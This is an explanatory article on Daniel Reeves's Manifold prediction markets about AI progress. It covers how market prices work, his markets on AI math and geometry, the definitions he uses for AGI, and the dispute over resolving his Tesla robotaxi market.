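# Daniel Reeves's use of Manifold prediction markets to track AI progress

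## Who is Daniel Reeves, and how does a Manifold market produce a probability?

Daniel Reeves is a computer scientist who co-founded Beeminder, an online service for keeping to personal goals, and writes AGI Friday, a weekly newsletter about where artificial intelligence is heading. He also writes questions for Manifold, a website where anyone can pose a question about the future and other users bet on the answer with play money called mana (written Ṁ). The betting gives each question a price between 0% and 100%, which people read as the probability that the answer will be yes. Many of Reeves's questions are about when AI will reach a specific milestone, such as passing a strict Turing test, outperforming the best mathematicians or driving a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. He cites these markets in the newsletter, often to record his own predictions.

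Reeves has a PhD in computer science and specialized in AI before the field was all neural networks, as his Beeminder co-founder Bethany Soule mentions in her introduction to his *Clarifying Beeminder's AI Policy* (2026). He has been betting publicly since 2008 on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across mental work, will arrive. In 2010 he and several coauthors published "Prediction Without Markets", which compares prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models. Beeminder is also a kind of wager, in which users commit to a goal, the site plots their progress, and they pay if they fall behind.

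AGI Friday was running by March 2025, since Reeves quotes an issue from that month in the April issue, *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis This Summer*. In AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears*, he calls his general position "Massive Uncertainty". He thinks nobody has much of a clue where AI is going, and that everything from *Star Trek* to *The Matrix* is possible, including many years in which little changes. That view gives him an obvious reason to deal in probabilities.

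A typical issue of AGI Friday has one main argument followed by a news roundup. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), Reeves argued about whether AI will soon forecast much better than people. He also reviewed that week's new models, looked back at what he had written a year earlier, and agonized over his family's Tesla, which had just backed itself into a concrete pillar. He writes a lot about self-driving cars in the newsletter.

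The newsletter's readership jumped in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander listed it among "new-ish AI policy substacks" in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for April 2025* (2025), alongside the newsletters of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Alexander linked to Reeves's post on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. Reeves opened his next issue by greeting the "drastically more" people now reading.

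### From a question to a price

A Manifold market starts when a user writes a question and its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what counts as a yes. Reeves's criteria can be long. His market *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?* has eleven numbered clarifications. For a yes, an AI system has to make a believable photo of anybody from a text description and up to 50 sample images, within an hour and for $100 or less. It gets ten tries. The page also held Reeves's general thoughts on AI "bulls" and "bears" until he moved them to the newsletter.

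The creator also sets a market's opening probability. In December 2025, Reeves challenged people to find a math problem that he could solve and the leading AI models could not, and he opened a market on whether anyone would. He explained in AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* that the probability at that point was just his own estimate, a 67% chance that no one would find such a problem. A new market reflects only its creator's opinion until other people bet.

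Users bet by buying shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. A NO share does the reverse. One of each is always worth Ṁ1, so the two prices must add up to Ṁ1. If YES costs Ṁ0.67, NO costs Ṁ0.33. At those prices, a user who thinks the chance of YES is above 67% expects to profit by buying YES, and one who thinks it is lower expects to profit by buying NO. The price stops moving when nobody with mana to spare thinks it is wrong enough to bet on, which is why the YES price can be read as a probability.

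On a stock exchange every buyer needs a seller. Most questions on Manifold have too few traders for that, so a program called an automated market maker takes the other side. It holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sets the price according to how many of each it has left. In the simplest version, the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares must come out the same after every trade, and

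price of YES = NO shares ÷ (YES shares + NO shares).

Manifold's own formula adds a weight that lets a market open at any price the creator likes, but the principle is the same.

Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind. The product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader now bets Ṁ20 on YES:

1. The program turns the Ṁ20 into 20 YES shares and 20 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 120 of each.
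2. To bring the product back to 10,000 with 120 NO shares, the pool can keep only 83.3 YES shares. The trader gets the other 36.7.
3. The new price is 120 ÷ 203.3, or 59%.

The trader has paid about Ṁ0.55 a share, which is between the old price and the new one. Ignoring any trading fees, the shares pay Ṁ36.7 if the market resolves YES, for a profit of Ṁ16.7, and if it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ20. Suppose a second trader then thinks 59% is too high and puts Ṁ20 on NO. The same stake now buys 43.2 shares, because NO is cheaper than YES, and the price drops to 48%, a little below where it began.

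How far a bet moves the price depends on the size of the pool, which traders call liquidity. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind instead of 100, the first trader's Ṁ20 would have moved the price from 50% to only 51%. A trader who believed the probability was 70% could push the price there with about Ṁ53 in the smaller pool, but would need about Ṁ528 in the larger one. Manifold starts newcomers with Ṁ1,000, and bets on the deepfakes market have ranged from Ṁ5 to at least Ṁ3,000. In a market with a small pool, a single newcomer can therefore set the price, at least until another trader notices and bets against it.

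Traders can sell their shares at the current price at any time or hold them until the creator resolves the market as YES, NO or N/A. An N/A resolution cancels the market and undoes its trades. Reeves uses this in Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, a conditional market that resolves N/A if AGI arrives first. Traders there can ignore the possibility that AGI arrives first, because their bets would then neither win nor lose. The price is therefore the probability of superhuman math by the deadline, given that AGI does not arrive first.

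Manifold also lets a creator resolve a market to a percentage, in which case a YES share pays that fraction of Ṁ1. Reeves once experimented with this by asking whether Joe Biden would still be president at the end of October 2022, but writing the question so that it would resolve to whatever price the market had settled on. It ended at 81%, although Biden was plainly still in office, because traders were betting on one another's bets and the payout didn't depend on the facts. In an ordinary market, the facts affect the payout only through the creator's ruling, so a 60% price strictly means a 60% chance that the creator will resolve the market YES.

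### The AI markets

Reeves trades on Manifold under the name dreev. A June 2026 third-party copy of Manifold's *Markets by Daniel Reeves* lists 40 markets, 17 of them about AI or self-driving cars. The other 23 include the largest of all, on whether China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2024, with Ṁ1.1 million traded, and a much smaller one on whether Delta Airlines would find some lost bags.

The copy puts dollar signs in front of the volumes, but the amounts are in mana. It lists the deepfakes market with a volume of $719K and a price of 81%, and Manifold's own page showed Ṁ720k and 81% a month earlier. Volume is all the mana traders have staked or cashed out since the market opened, so the same mana counts each time it changes hands. The table lists the 14 main AI markets in order of volume. For closed markets, a figure near 100% points to YES and one near 0% to NO.

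| Question (shortened) | Traders | Volume | Price, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Longbets Turing test by end of 2029 | 985 | Ṁ744K | 54% |
| Instant deepfakes of anyone by end of 2027 | 501 | Ṁ719K | 81% |
| AI solves confusing but elementary geometry problems in 2024 | 308 | Ṁ280K | closed, 5% |
| Superhuman math before 2030, if no AGI yet | 107 | Ṁ167K | 26% |
| ChatGPT o3 makes egregious errors | 158 | Ṁ121K | closed, 99% |
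| Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus | 120 | Ṁ80K | 25% |
| Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025 | 245 | Ṁ70K | 14% |
| GPT-5-Thinking makes egregious errors on text questions | 174 | Ṁ61K | closed, 95% |
| AI is life-changing for "muggles" (ordinary people) by end of 2029 | 112 | Ṁ29K | 77% |
| Level 5 self-driving cars in a major US city before 2030 | 123 | Ṁ23K | 78% |
| AI has a sudden trillion-dollar impact by end of 2023 | 86 | Ṁ19K | closed, 1% |
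| The specific year we reach AGI | 72 | Ṁ11K | one price per year |
| AI beats technical non-mathematicians at all math | 60 | Ṁ10K | 29% |
| OpenAI reaches $100 billion revenue in 2028 | 33 | Ṁ9K | 59% |

The top two markets account for more than 60% of the volume in the table, but volume is a poor guide to how many people took part because a few enthusiasts can trade heavily. The superhuman math market and the "muggles" market had nearly the same number of traders, but the first averaged about Ṁ1,560 of trading per person and the second about Ṁ260. The Tesla market is about the summer of 2025 but was still open, at 14%, the following June. By then, its price depended more on how people would judge a past event than on anything still to come.

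Two of the questions are based on bets between other people. One is the Longbets Turing test, which comes from a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a machine will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who thinks none will. In that version of the test, judges vote after a series of interviews, according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

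The other wager is between Brundage and Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his doubts about generative AI. Under their published terms, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. The traders on Reeves's market put that chance at 25%. Brundage may well have had reasons besides profit for accepting the terms, but the gap between 91% and 25% is a fair measure of how much a bet between two people depends on who makes it.

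Other people's markets refer to some of Reeves's, so many traders rely on his definitions even if they have never bet in his markets. In November 2025, a Manifold moderator made his market on the year of AGI the baseline for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which has had more than ten times the volume. If Reeves's market rules out every year through 2027, Manifold's resolves NO as well. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the large clock on the site's AI page, also links to Reeves's Turing-test market for the site's view of the Longbets version.

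### Reeves as a trader

Reeves trades in his own markets and is open about it. On Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* he told other users that betting is most of his motivation for creating markets. The evidence of how well he does is mostly his own remarks, because neither the June 2026 listing nor the individual market pages show his profit, number of trades or rank among Manifold users.

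In an April 2025 issue of AGI Friday, Reeves wrote that he had lost mana by underestimating Elon Musk, for instance by doubting that Musk was serious about launching xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. He did not say how much he had lost. He mentioned the losses as a caution against his own judgment, because in the same issue he staked his credibility on Tesla not starting a truly driverless taxi service in Austin that summer.

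At other times Reeves overestimated progress. In 2011 he predicted that by 2021 cars would drive themselves on freeways at level 3, where the person in the driver's seat can read a book but must take over when the car beeps. In 2025 he could point only to systems like Mercedes's, which worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in traffic jams, below 40 mph and in good weather. In May 2025 he asked whether AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had sped up some of the company's AI training by about 1%, was the beginning of AI that improves itself. By December he was telling readers of AGI Friday that the suggestion was "a bit over-bullish in hindsight".

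Reeves deserves credit for mentioning these losses, but writers choose which losses to mention, and a handful of them can't show whether he beats the average trader. That uncertainty hardly matters for the Turing-test market, which has 985 traders, but it matters more for the question about OpenAI's revenue. Only 33 people had traded on that question by June 2026, so an opening estimate and a few early bets could still account for much of the price.

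## Which AI abilities has Reeves asked about, and what did the prices show?

Reeves tends to ask about abilities that he or others once thought would require AGI. People used to think that about grandmaster-level chess, and until 2022 he was sure it was true of explaining jokes. AI learned to do both without becoming AGI. His later markets cover harder candidates, from simple geometry puzzles to all of mathematics.

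### Geometric reasoning

Reeves ran two markets on whether AI would be able to solve "confusing but elementary" geometry problems in 2024. One allowed any AI system and drew 308 traders. The other allowed only large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and drew 34. They closed at 5% and 4%, respectively. These are last prices, but they point clearly to NO. For comparison, the same Manifold listing shows 99% for the market on whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter would go through, which it did.

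An example of confusing but elementary geometry came up later in the comments on Manifold's *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?* The question was how many pieces, at most, you can get from a bagel with one flat cut. The answer is two, however you tilt the knife, but Reeves noted that even very smart people will believe a complicated-sounding argument for three.

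In April 2025, less than four months after the deadline, Reeves announced that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had "saturated" his personal geometric reasoning benchmark. He dared readers to confuse it with any spatial question, even one they couldn't solve themselves without pencil and paper. In AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, he called this a big deal because six months earlier, failures at geometric reasoning had seemed central to the case that AGI was a long way off. Those failures suggested that AI had no coherent model of even a tiny world of shapes on a page.

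The traders who bet on NO were right about 2024, but that doesn't show they judged AI's progress correctly, because NO pays the same whether they expected success the following spring or never. The price of a market with a deadline also falls as time runs out, even if nobody's view of the technology changes. If AI has a 10% chance of solving these problems in any given month, the price should be 72% with a year to go, 10% with a month to go and 5% with two weeks to go. So a trader could think 5% was the right price in mid-December and still expect that AI will probably succeed within the next year.

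Reeves's judgment in April, which he based on his own questions, may have been a little generous. When he tried the bagel problem the following winter, GPT-5.2 got it wrong without web search, although Google's Gemini got it right.

### Egregious errors

Reeves praised o4-mini-high but added that AI sometimes fails in ways no human could. He asked in two markets whether particular OpenAI models make "egregious errors". The market on o3, which OpenAI released alongside o4-mini, closed at a 99% probability of YES. The market on GPT-5-Thinking closed at 95%, and it counted only questions posed purely in text, so errors in reading images didn't qualify.

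Scott Alexander used the same phrase in his own Manifold market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs…*, and his definition is a reasonable guide to how bad an error has to be, though it doesn't govern Reeves's markets. Marcus, or someone in his role, has to find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. Bizarre, hacking-like tricks don't count. Traders still disagreed about what qualifies. One gave the example of chatbots inventing new pieces in the middle of a chess game, and another replied that he had done that himself as a teenager while playing blindfold.

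Simple math mistakes were easy to find in 2025. A commenter on Reeves's math market posted an easy question about circles, and o3 gave the same wrong answer every time. *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, from the United Nations University, describes an equation whose solution is 0.79. In one mode GPT-5 answered −0.21, which is off by exactly 1, and in another it wrote a short program and got the answer right, probably because different models handled the two requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chooses between them. Reeves's market named the reasoning model, so a mistake by the fast one did not count.

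A market like this can close near 100% even as the model improves, because a few bad answers, however rare, are enough for YES. So o3 could make egregious errors in the same spring that a related model answered the last of Reeves's geometry questions. Alexander's market is a better measure of the trend because it sets a minimum failure rate and concerns 2028. In October 2025 it stood at 43%, so traders thought it slightly more likely than not that such errors would be gone by 2028.

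### AI against one non-mathematician

In December 2025, Reeves opened a market at 67% and gave people until January 10 to find a math problem that he could solve but the leading models couldn't. The market would resolve NO if anyone succeeded, but he suspected nobody would. He has an undergraduate degree in math and computer science and a PhD in algorithmic game theory, and he considered himself a decent benchmark for a technical person who isn't a mathematician.

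The rules favored the AI in some ways and Reeves in others. The AI could write and run code, and only one of GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to succeed. It had to do so on the first attempt, without a follow-up such as "are you sure?". Reeves could take hints from people or AI, as long as he believed he would have solved the problem alone in about two full days. Trick questions did not count, and neither did AI mistakes that Reeves would have made himself.

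That last rule excluded a puzzle he liked. A swimmer in the middle of a round lake wants to reach the shore before a man with a chainsaw, who can run along the bank but can't enter the water. The natural strategy requires her to swim at a little over 24% of his running speed, but the best strategy requires only about 22%. All three models wrongly gave the answer for the natural strategy, and Reeves admitted in AGI Friday that he would have too.

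Only one problem seriously threatened a NO resolution. The task is to prove that a number of any length can be reduced to a single digit in at most three moves. Each move splits the number's digits into pieces at any chosen points and adds up the pieces. For example, 124 can become 12 + 4 = 16, and then 1 + 6 = 7.

Reeves first thought he had a counterexample because he wrongly assumed that the best move was always to add the digits one by one. For a 1 followed by twenty-two 9s, adding single digits takes four moves, giving 199, then 19, then 10, then 1. Keeping the first two digits together as 19 takes only three, giving 208, then 10, then 1.

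The eventual proof builds on that trick. Keeping two neighboring digits together raises the total by at most 81. If the digits add up to 100 or more, you can join pairs one after another until the total is just above a round number such as 2,000. Nearly all of its digits are then zeros, so a second move brings it down to 18 or less and a third to a single digit. (Smaller digit sums need no trick.)

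Reeves reached his solution through long discussions with GPT-5.2, which he said deserved to be first author. But when GPT-5.2 worked alone, the user who had posed the problem found a false claim central to its proof and compared the proof to the work of a student running out of time in an exam. Reeves estimated a 50% chance that he had contributed meaningfully and a 50% chance that he could have solved the problem alone in two days. He multiplied the two and suggested resolving the market to 25%.

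A trader objected that the answer should be 75%. The rules appeared to require both conditions for a human victory. If each condition has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%, which leaves 75% for the AI, the YES side. Reeves's figure would be right if either condition were enough for him to win. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a person who could have solved the problem alone probably did contribute something. If they were always both true or both false, either reading of the rules would give 50%.

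In late January, Reeves wrote in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* that he was "agonizing" over the resolution. He thought the answer was "pretty much yes" but that he might be escaping on a technicality. The price was 28% on February 7, and in June the market was still open at 29%. AI had done about as well as Reeves predicted, so the fall from 67% is not a sign that it did worse than expected. The price had settled near the 25% he had floated as a resolution.

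### Superhuman mathematics

The superhuman math market has much stricter criteria. The AI must be able to solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medalists (winners of the best-known prize in mathematics) can solve. The problem can cite any peer-reviewed paper as background. The AI must also be cheaper and faster than the best humans, and max out every math benchmark. It doesn't need a mathematician's taste in choosing which questions to ask, and its developer doesn't have to release it to the public.

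Reeves at first stayed out of the market because he felt clueless. Almost immediately after writing that, he decided that 50% was too high and chose to bet. He promised to be open about his reasoning and to let someone else make the final decision if necessary. Another trader bought at least Ṁ7,500 of NO because he thought it absurd that AI could make human mathematicians obsolete in four and a half years. This trader also thought language models had no chance of sweeping the top high-school olympiads within a year. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025, although a gold medal doesn't require a perfect score.

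After the olympiad result, the market's price was low, at 18% on September 13, 2025, 19% on October 29 and 26% on June 10, 2026. Trading between the last two dates totaled only about Ṁ27K.

Most of the year's biggest AI results in mathematics came after that June price. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that an OpenAI model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in May. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra. Roytburg (2026) reported on the reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem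 in mathematics.

Few traders expected that. In February, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance to no proof, 20% to a proof by humans and AI together, and 3% to a proof by AI alone. The market had only 16 traders and Ṁ282 of volume, so those prices reflect very few opinions.

The Riemann proof does not by itself settle Reeves's market. A trader had asked him in advance whether solving a famous conjecture would count, and he wrote a rule for an AI that solves one yet is "routinely stumped" by much easier problems. The test is whether a human with the AI's abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time, or at least the greatest raw problem solver. In Manifold's September 2025 copy of the rules, the easier problems were ones that "human mathematicians" can do. By late October, Reeves had changed this to "amateur human mathematicians",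 which makes the example more extreme and gives less guidance on an AI that fails only on problems for professionals.

That roughly describes the AI of 2026. Reeves's contest suggests that amateurs can rarely stump the best models, since a month of trying produced one borderline problem. Professionals could still stump them in June. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best AI scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and fell short of top mathematicians. The title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, refers to this unevenness.

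When Reeves proposed the greatest-mathematician test, the trader with the large NO position objected that an AI could write 300 papers for a top journal just by finding counterexamples, and that it would be stupid to resolve YES for that. The unit distance and Jacobian results fit his description because both refuted a conjecture. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence for YES because it isn't a counterexample.

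The cost rule looks easier to meet. An internal OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. But Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts failed for every one that worked, each solution would cost closer to $20,000, which is still little compared with what a team of Fields medalists would cost.

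The rule that AI must max out every math benchmark could be the hardest to meet. GPT-6 Astra led on math benchmarks by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but leading is far short of maxing out every one. Epoch also now has a benchmark of unsolved research problems, so the rule, read literally, would require AI to solve problems that no Fields medalist has solved. That is more than the market's main question asks, and Reeves would presumably waive that requirement.

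Under the market's rules, the results so far don't justify a YES resolution, because different systems achieved them and they don't show that AI can solve everything the best humans can. Still, the market runs for three more years, and a 26% probability looks low after November.

### What the conditional price leaves out

The 26% was never the overall chance of superhuman math before 2030, because the market is conditional on AGI (here, AI that can do essentially all remote work) not coming first. Only two outcomes pay anyone, so the price should be

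price = P(mathematics first) ÷ [P(mathematics first) + P(neither before 2030)].

If there is a 40% chance that AGI comes first, the other 60% is divided between the two outcomes that count. At a market price of 26%, superhuman math gets 26% of that 60%, or 15.6 percentage points. If AGI would include superhuman math, as it should if it can do a mathematician's job, the 40% should be added to those 15.6 points. The overall chance of superhuman math is then 55.6%, more than double the market price. With only a 10% chance that AGI comes first, the overall chance at the same price would be about 33%.

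The formula also makes the rise from 19% to 26% harder to interpret, because the price could rise that much without anyone thinking math was more likely to come first. Suppose traders began with a 15% chance of math first, 63% of neither and 22% of AGI first. The price would be 15 ÷ (15 + 63), or 19%. If they then decided AGI was coming sooner and moved 20 points from "neither" to "AGI first", the price would rise to 15 ÷ (15 + 43), or 26%.

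This matters less if AI masters mathematics well before other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a plausible period of several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when AI is vastly superhuman at math but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. If that is right, AGI is unlikely to come first, so the market price is close to the overall probability.

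## How does Reeves decide what counts as AGI or as a robotaxi?

The superhuman math market resolves N/A if AGI comes first, so somebody has to decide when AGI has arrived. Reeves has a separate market on that question, and its definition of AGI was still a draft in October 2025 after months of discussion. His market on Tesla's robotaxis was still open more than nine months after its deadline, even though it looked easier to settle because it concerned one company in one city by one date.

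### The year of AGI

In the Manifold market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, Reeves wanted a question that "won't accidentally resolve YES on a technicality". After AI learned to play chess and explain jokes, he no longer trusted any single skill as the test. He also didn't want to define AGI by the upheaval it causes, because he thinks the researcher Eric Drexler could be right that AGI will arrive without radically disrupting the world.

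He settled on the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* quotes Aschenbrenner's description of an AI agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages colleagues on Slack and can finish a project that would take a person weeks. Reeves's test is whether anyone hiring for a remote job would prefer the AI. Only the work matters, so it makes no difference if an employer picks a human for legal or public-relations reasons.

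Reeves allows that people might still hire a rare superstar who costs a fortune or someone barely literate who costs very little. Between those extremes, the AI should nearly always be the better deal. In economic terms, Reeves wants AI to cover almost all of the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between quality and price. An AI that is slower but much cheaper than a human, or more expensive but much faster, could count if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone, but one that is both slower and more expensive doesn't count. The developer doesn't have to release the AI, but Reeves won't just take the word of someone like Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO.

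He still had to decide which humans the AI must beat. One commenter posted a list of criteria drafted by the AI model Claude, including a 90% success rate on assigned tasks. Reeves preferred to ask simply whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally choose AI, perhaps over a typical college-educated native speaker in a rich country. In April 2025 he recommended a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI as competent if it matches the median skilled adult, expert if it reaches the top 10% and virtuoso if it reaches the top 1%. He left the choice among these thresholds open, although it could shift the answer by years. For example, an employer who wants an excellent accountant would still hire a person over an AI that is only competent.

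The role of the Turing test also changed. In an earlier version of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* page, an AI had to pass a very hard Turing test to count as AGI. The judges would be PhD-level experts in AI, the human contestants would be PhD-level scientists or engineers, and each interview would last at least two hours. Reeves didn't consider passing sufficient, because an AI might stay coherent for a few hours and still be unable to plan over weeks.

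A commenter called Primer objected that an AI can pass the test only by fooling people, so an honest AI could never qualify as AGI. Reeves suggested having the human contestants pretend to be machines too, which would make "are you human?" a useless question. Primer replied that nobody would run such a test. Another commenter said that the test measures skill at imitating humans, and that an AI could lack this skill but be better than people at everything else. Reeves thought these problems were fixable, but he changed the rule so that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for counting as AGI, which was sensible because employers don't need an AI to pass for human.

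### A creator who bets while the rules change

Reeves opened the market with a warning in capital letters not to trade in it yet. He wanted people to ask questions until they were satisfied with the definition, so that the resolution was less likely to depend on his judgment. People also agree on rules more easily before anyone has a stake in them. By October 2025, the warning was still up, but 40 people had traded a total of Ṁ7,218.

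Reeves was also betting in the market, and Primer objected to a creator trading while actively changing the criteria. Primer proposed running a provisional market just to work out the rules, then cancelling it and starting the real one, perhaps with someone else in charge. Another trader withdrew a Ṁ5 bet because even good criteria leave room for judgment calls.

Reeves answered that anyone unhappy with the rules could just wait. He argued that defining and resolving markets is so hard that trust in the creator matters more than whether the creator has a stake. He wouldn't mind Scott Alexander betting in his own market, because he would expect Alexander to favor the other side for fear of seeming unfair. Reeves would rather trade with a creator who bets but explains their reasoning than with one who stays out and writes vague rules. As in his math market, he promised to hand the final decision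 to someone else if needed, but he admitted that traders would still have to trust him to judge when it was needed.

Reeves faced a conflict of interest in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* The user who created the market had deleted their account, and Reeves, as one of the site's moderators, was helping to pin down its definition of AGI. He disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, which would help his bets, so he was tempted to choose the Turing test to avoid any accusation of bias. He expected Alexander to lean against his own position in the same way. But doing so is also a bias, and here it would have hurt everyone else who had bet NO, many of them because they thought a Turing test wouldn't be enough.

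One trader there thought that even the remote-worker definition was too weak, because an AI could do a job without learning quickly from experience, which that market's description requires. The moderators eventually decided to use Reeves's market as a baseline. This allowed for the trader's objection, because Manifold treats a YES in Reeves's market only as a reason to look more closely.

Traders can wait, as Reeves says, but waiting doesn't help people who only read the price, or people who had already bet in the markets that now depend on his. A creator who is still writing the rules also knows better than anyone how they are likely to turn out. An outside judge can make the final ruling fair but can't undo an advantage gained earlier. Primer therefore has the better argument about the drafting stage, and Reeves could have answered most of it by following his own warning and not betting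 until the definition was finished.

### Why Reeves avoids N/A

Primer's plan also depended on an N/A resolution, and Reeves argues against such resolutions in his Manifold essay *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* He considers N/A a last resort, partly because it takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and had already sold. If traders think an N/A resolution is likely, they have less reason to work at getting the price right.

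Refunding traders can also be a way to cheat. Reeves imagines a market creator who bets that aliens will arrive by Christmas. When none do, the creator questions whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials, then suggests that it would be fairest to give everyone their money back. Suppose someone buys 100 YES shares at Ṁ0.50 each on an event with a 30% chance of happening. Without refunds, they lose Ṁ20 on average. If they can get a refund whenever the answer is NO, they gain Ṁ15 on average.

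When something only partly happened, Reeves prefers to resolve the market to a percentage, even if the market's creator has disappeared. He wrote in another comment on Manifold that moderators should then estimate the probability that the creator would have ruled YES.

Other users defended N/A. One pointed out that bookmakers cancel bets on a horse that doesn't start, because people want to bet on which horse is fastest, not on whether one will be withdrawn. Another plans N/A resolutions in advance for unlikely events unrelated to the main question. Reeves accepts N/A when the rules provide for it from the start, as they do in his math market. His rule of thumb is that N/A may be fair if the problem that led to it was equally likely however the question turned out. The alien market fails this test because its creator wants N/A only when there are no aliens.

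Primer's provisional market passes because it would have ended in N/A whatever happened, so nobody could have used the cancellation to escape a losing bet. Nobody could have won anything either, which would have made the price useless as a forecast, but the market was meant only to find the ambiguities.

Reeves's essay also allows N/A when a creator changes the criteria after people have bet and any ruling would be unfair to some of them. He can at least say he warned everyone in the AGI market, but he gave no such warning in the Tesla market.

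### No robotaxis this summer

In April 2025, Elon Musk was promising to launch a taxi service with unsupervised self-driving Teslas in Austin, Texas, in June. The car industry grades self-driving from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, where Reeves placed Tesla at the time, the car drives but a person has to watch the road and may need to grab the wheel. At level 4, where he placed the robotaxi company Waymo, nobody has to watch. If the car can't handle a situation, it stops safely and a remote human may tell it whether to go ahead or turn around, but the car still does the driving.

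Reeves predicted in AGI Friday that Tesla would not launch a level 4 service in June, July or August. He also predicted that Tesla would reach level 4 only after adopting things Musk had mocked Waymo for, such as laser sensors (lidar) and detailed maps. His Manifold market, *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025), already had eight rules in a copy from before the launch. At least ten members of the public had to have used the service by the end of August, and they had to be able to choose any destination. A human in the driver's seat would mean NO.

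Tesla launched on June 22 with the driver's seats empty and employees in the passenger seats. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes the self-driving expert Brad Templeton, who pointed out that every robotaxi company has tested with an employee who can intervene, usually called a safety driver. Tesla chose the first riders, many of whom were prominent fans. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the service had to be open to everyone in Austin to count. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of June that traders gave that less than a one-in-three chance of happening in July. Another user's market on Manifold, *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*, required a level 4 service with no safety driver by the end of June and resolved NO on July 3.

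Reeves's rules covered a person in the driver's seat but not one in the passenger seat. "Oh geez, it's like Elon Musk is trolling us," he wrote in a new rule on Manifold. He decided that the cars weren't level 4 if the monitors in the passenger seat had to watch the road constantly with a finger on an emergency brake, even if nobody ever touched the brake, because a car that would hit a child running into the road needs supervision even if no child runs out that summer.

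One trader tried to settle the cars' level using definitions from SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the car asks, and the trader argued that a monitor in the passenger seat can't do that. The trader concluded that the cars were above level 3 and, since SAE doesn't recognize fractions of a level, had to be level 4. Reeves replied that you could just as easily call them level 2, because at level 3 the human can stop watching the road, and perhaps these monitors couldn't. He thought the cars were clearly better than level 2 and possibly worse than level 4.

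He later called the launch a perfect "scissor statement" in a comment on the Manifold market *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* The term comes from a Scott Alexander story and means a claim that one group finds obviously true and another finds obviously false.

### From "will launch" to "we conclude"

The market's price rose from 14% in the spring to 50% in mid-July. By then Tesla had also delivered a car with nobody in it to a customer's home, and Reeves wrote that he was "looking wronger by the day". Around August 1 the price had fallen to 19%. In AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, he noted that the service had driven only 7,000 autonomous miles in its first month. With 10 to 20 cars, that is about 12 to 23 miles per car per day, which he thought closer to a controlled demonstration than a growing taxi business.

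Tesla's deadline remained August 31, but Reeves gave himself longer to decide whether Tesla had met it. By October, the Manifold market had a new title, *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), which more accurately described what traders were betting on.

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, before the launch | 14% | 18 | Manifold |
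| Mid-July 2025 | 50% | 112 | Manifold |
| About August 1, 2025 | 19% | not given | AGI Friday |
| October 13, 2025 | 4% | 231 | Manifold |
| October 29, 2025 | 13% | 232 | Manifold |
| December 14, 2025 | 10% | 234 | Manifold |
| March 2026 | 9% | 245 | Manifold |
| April 2026 | 11% | 245 | Manifold |
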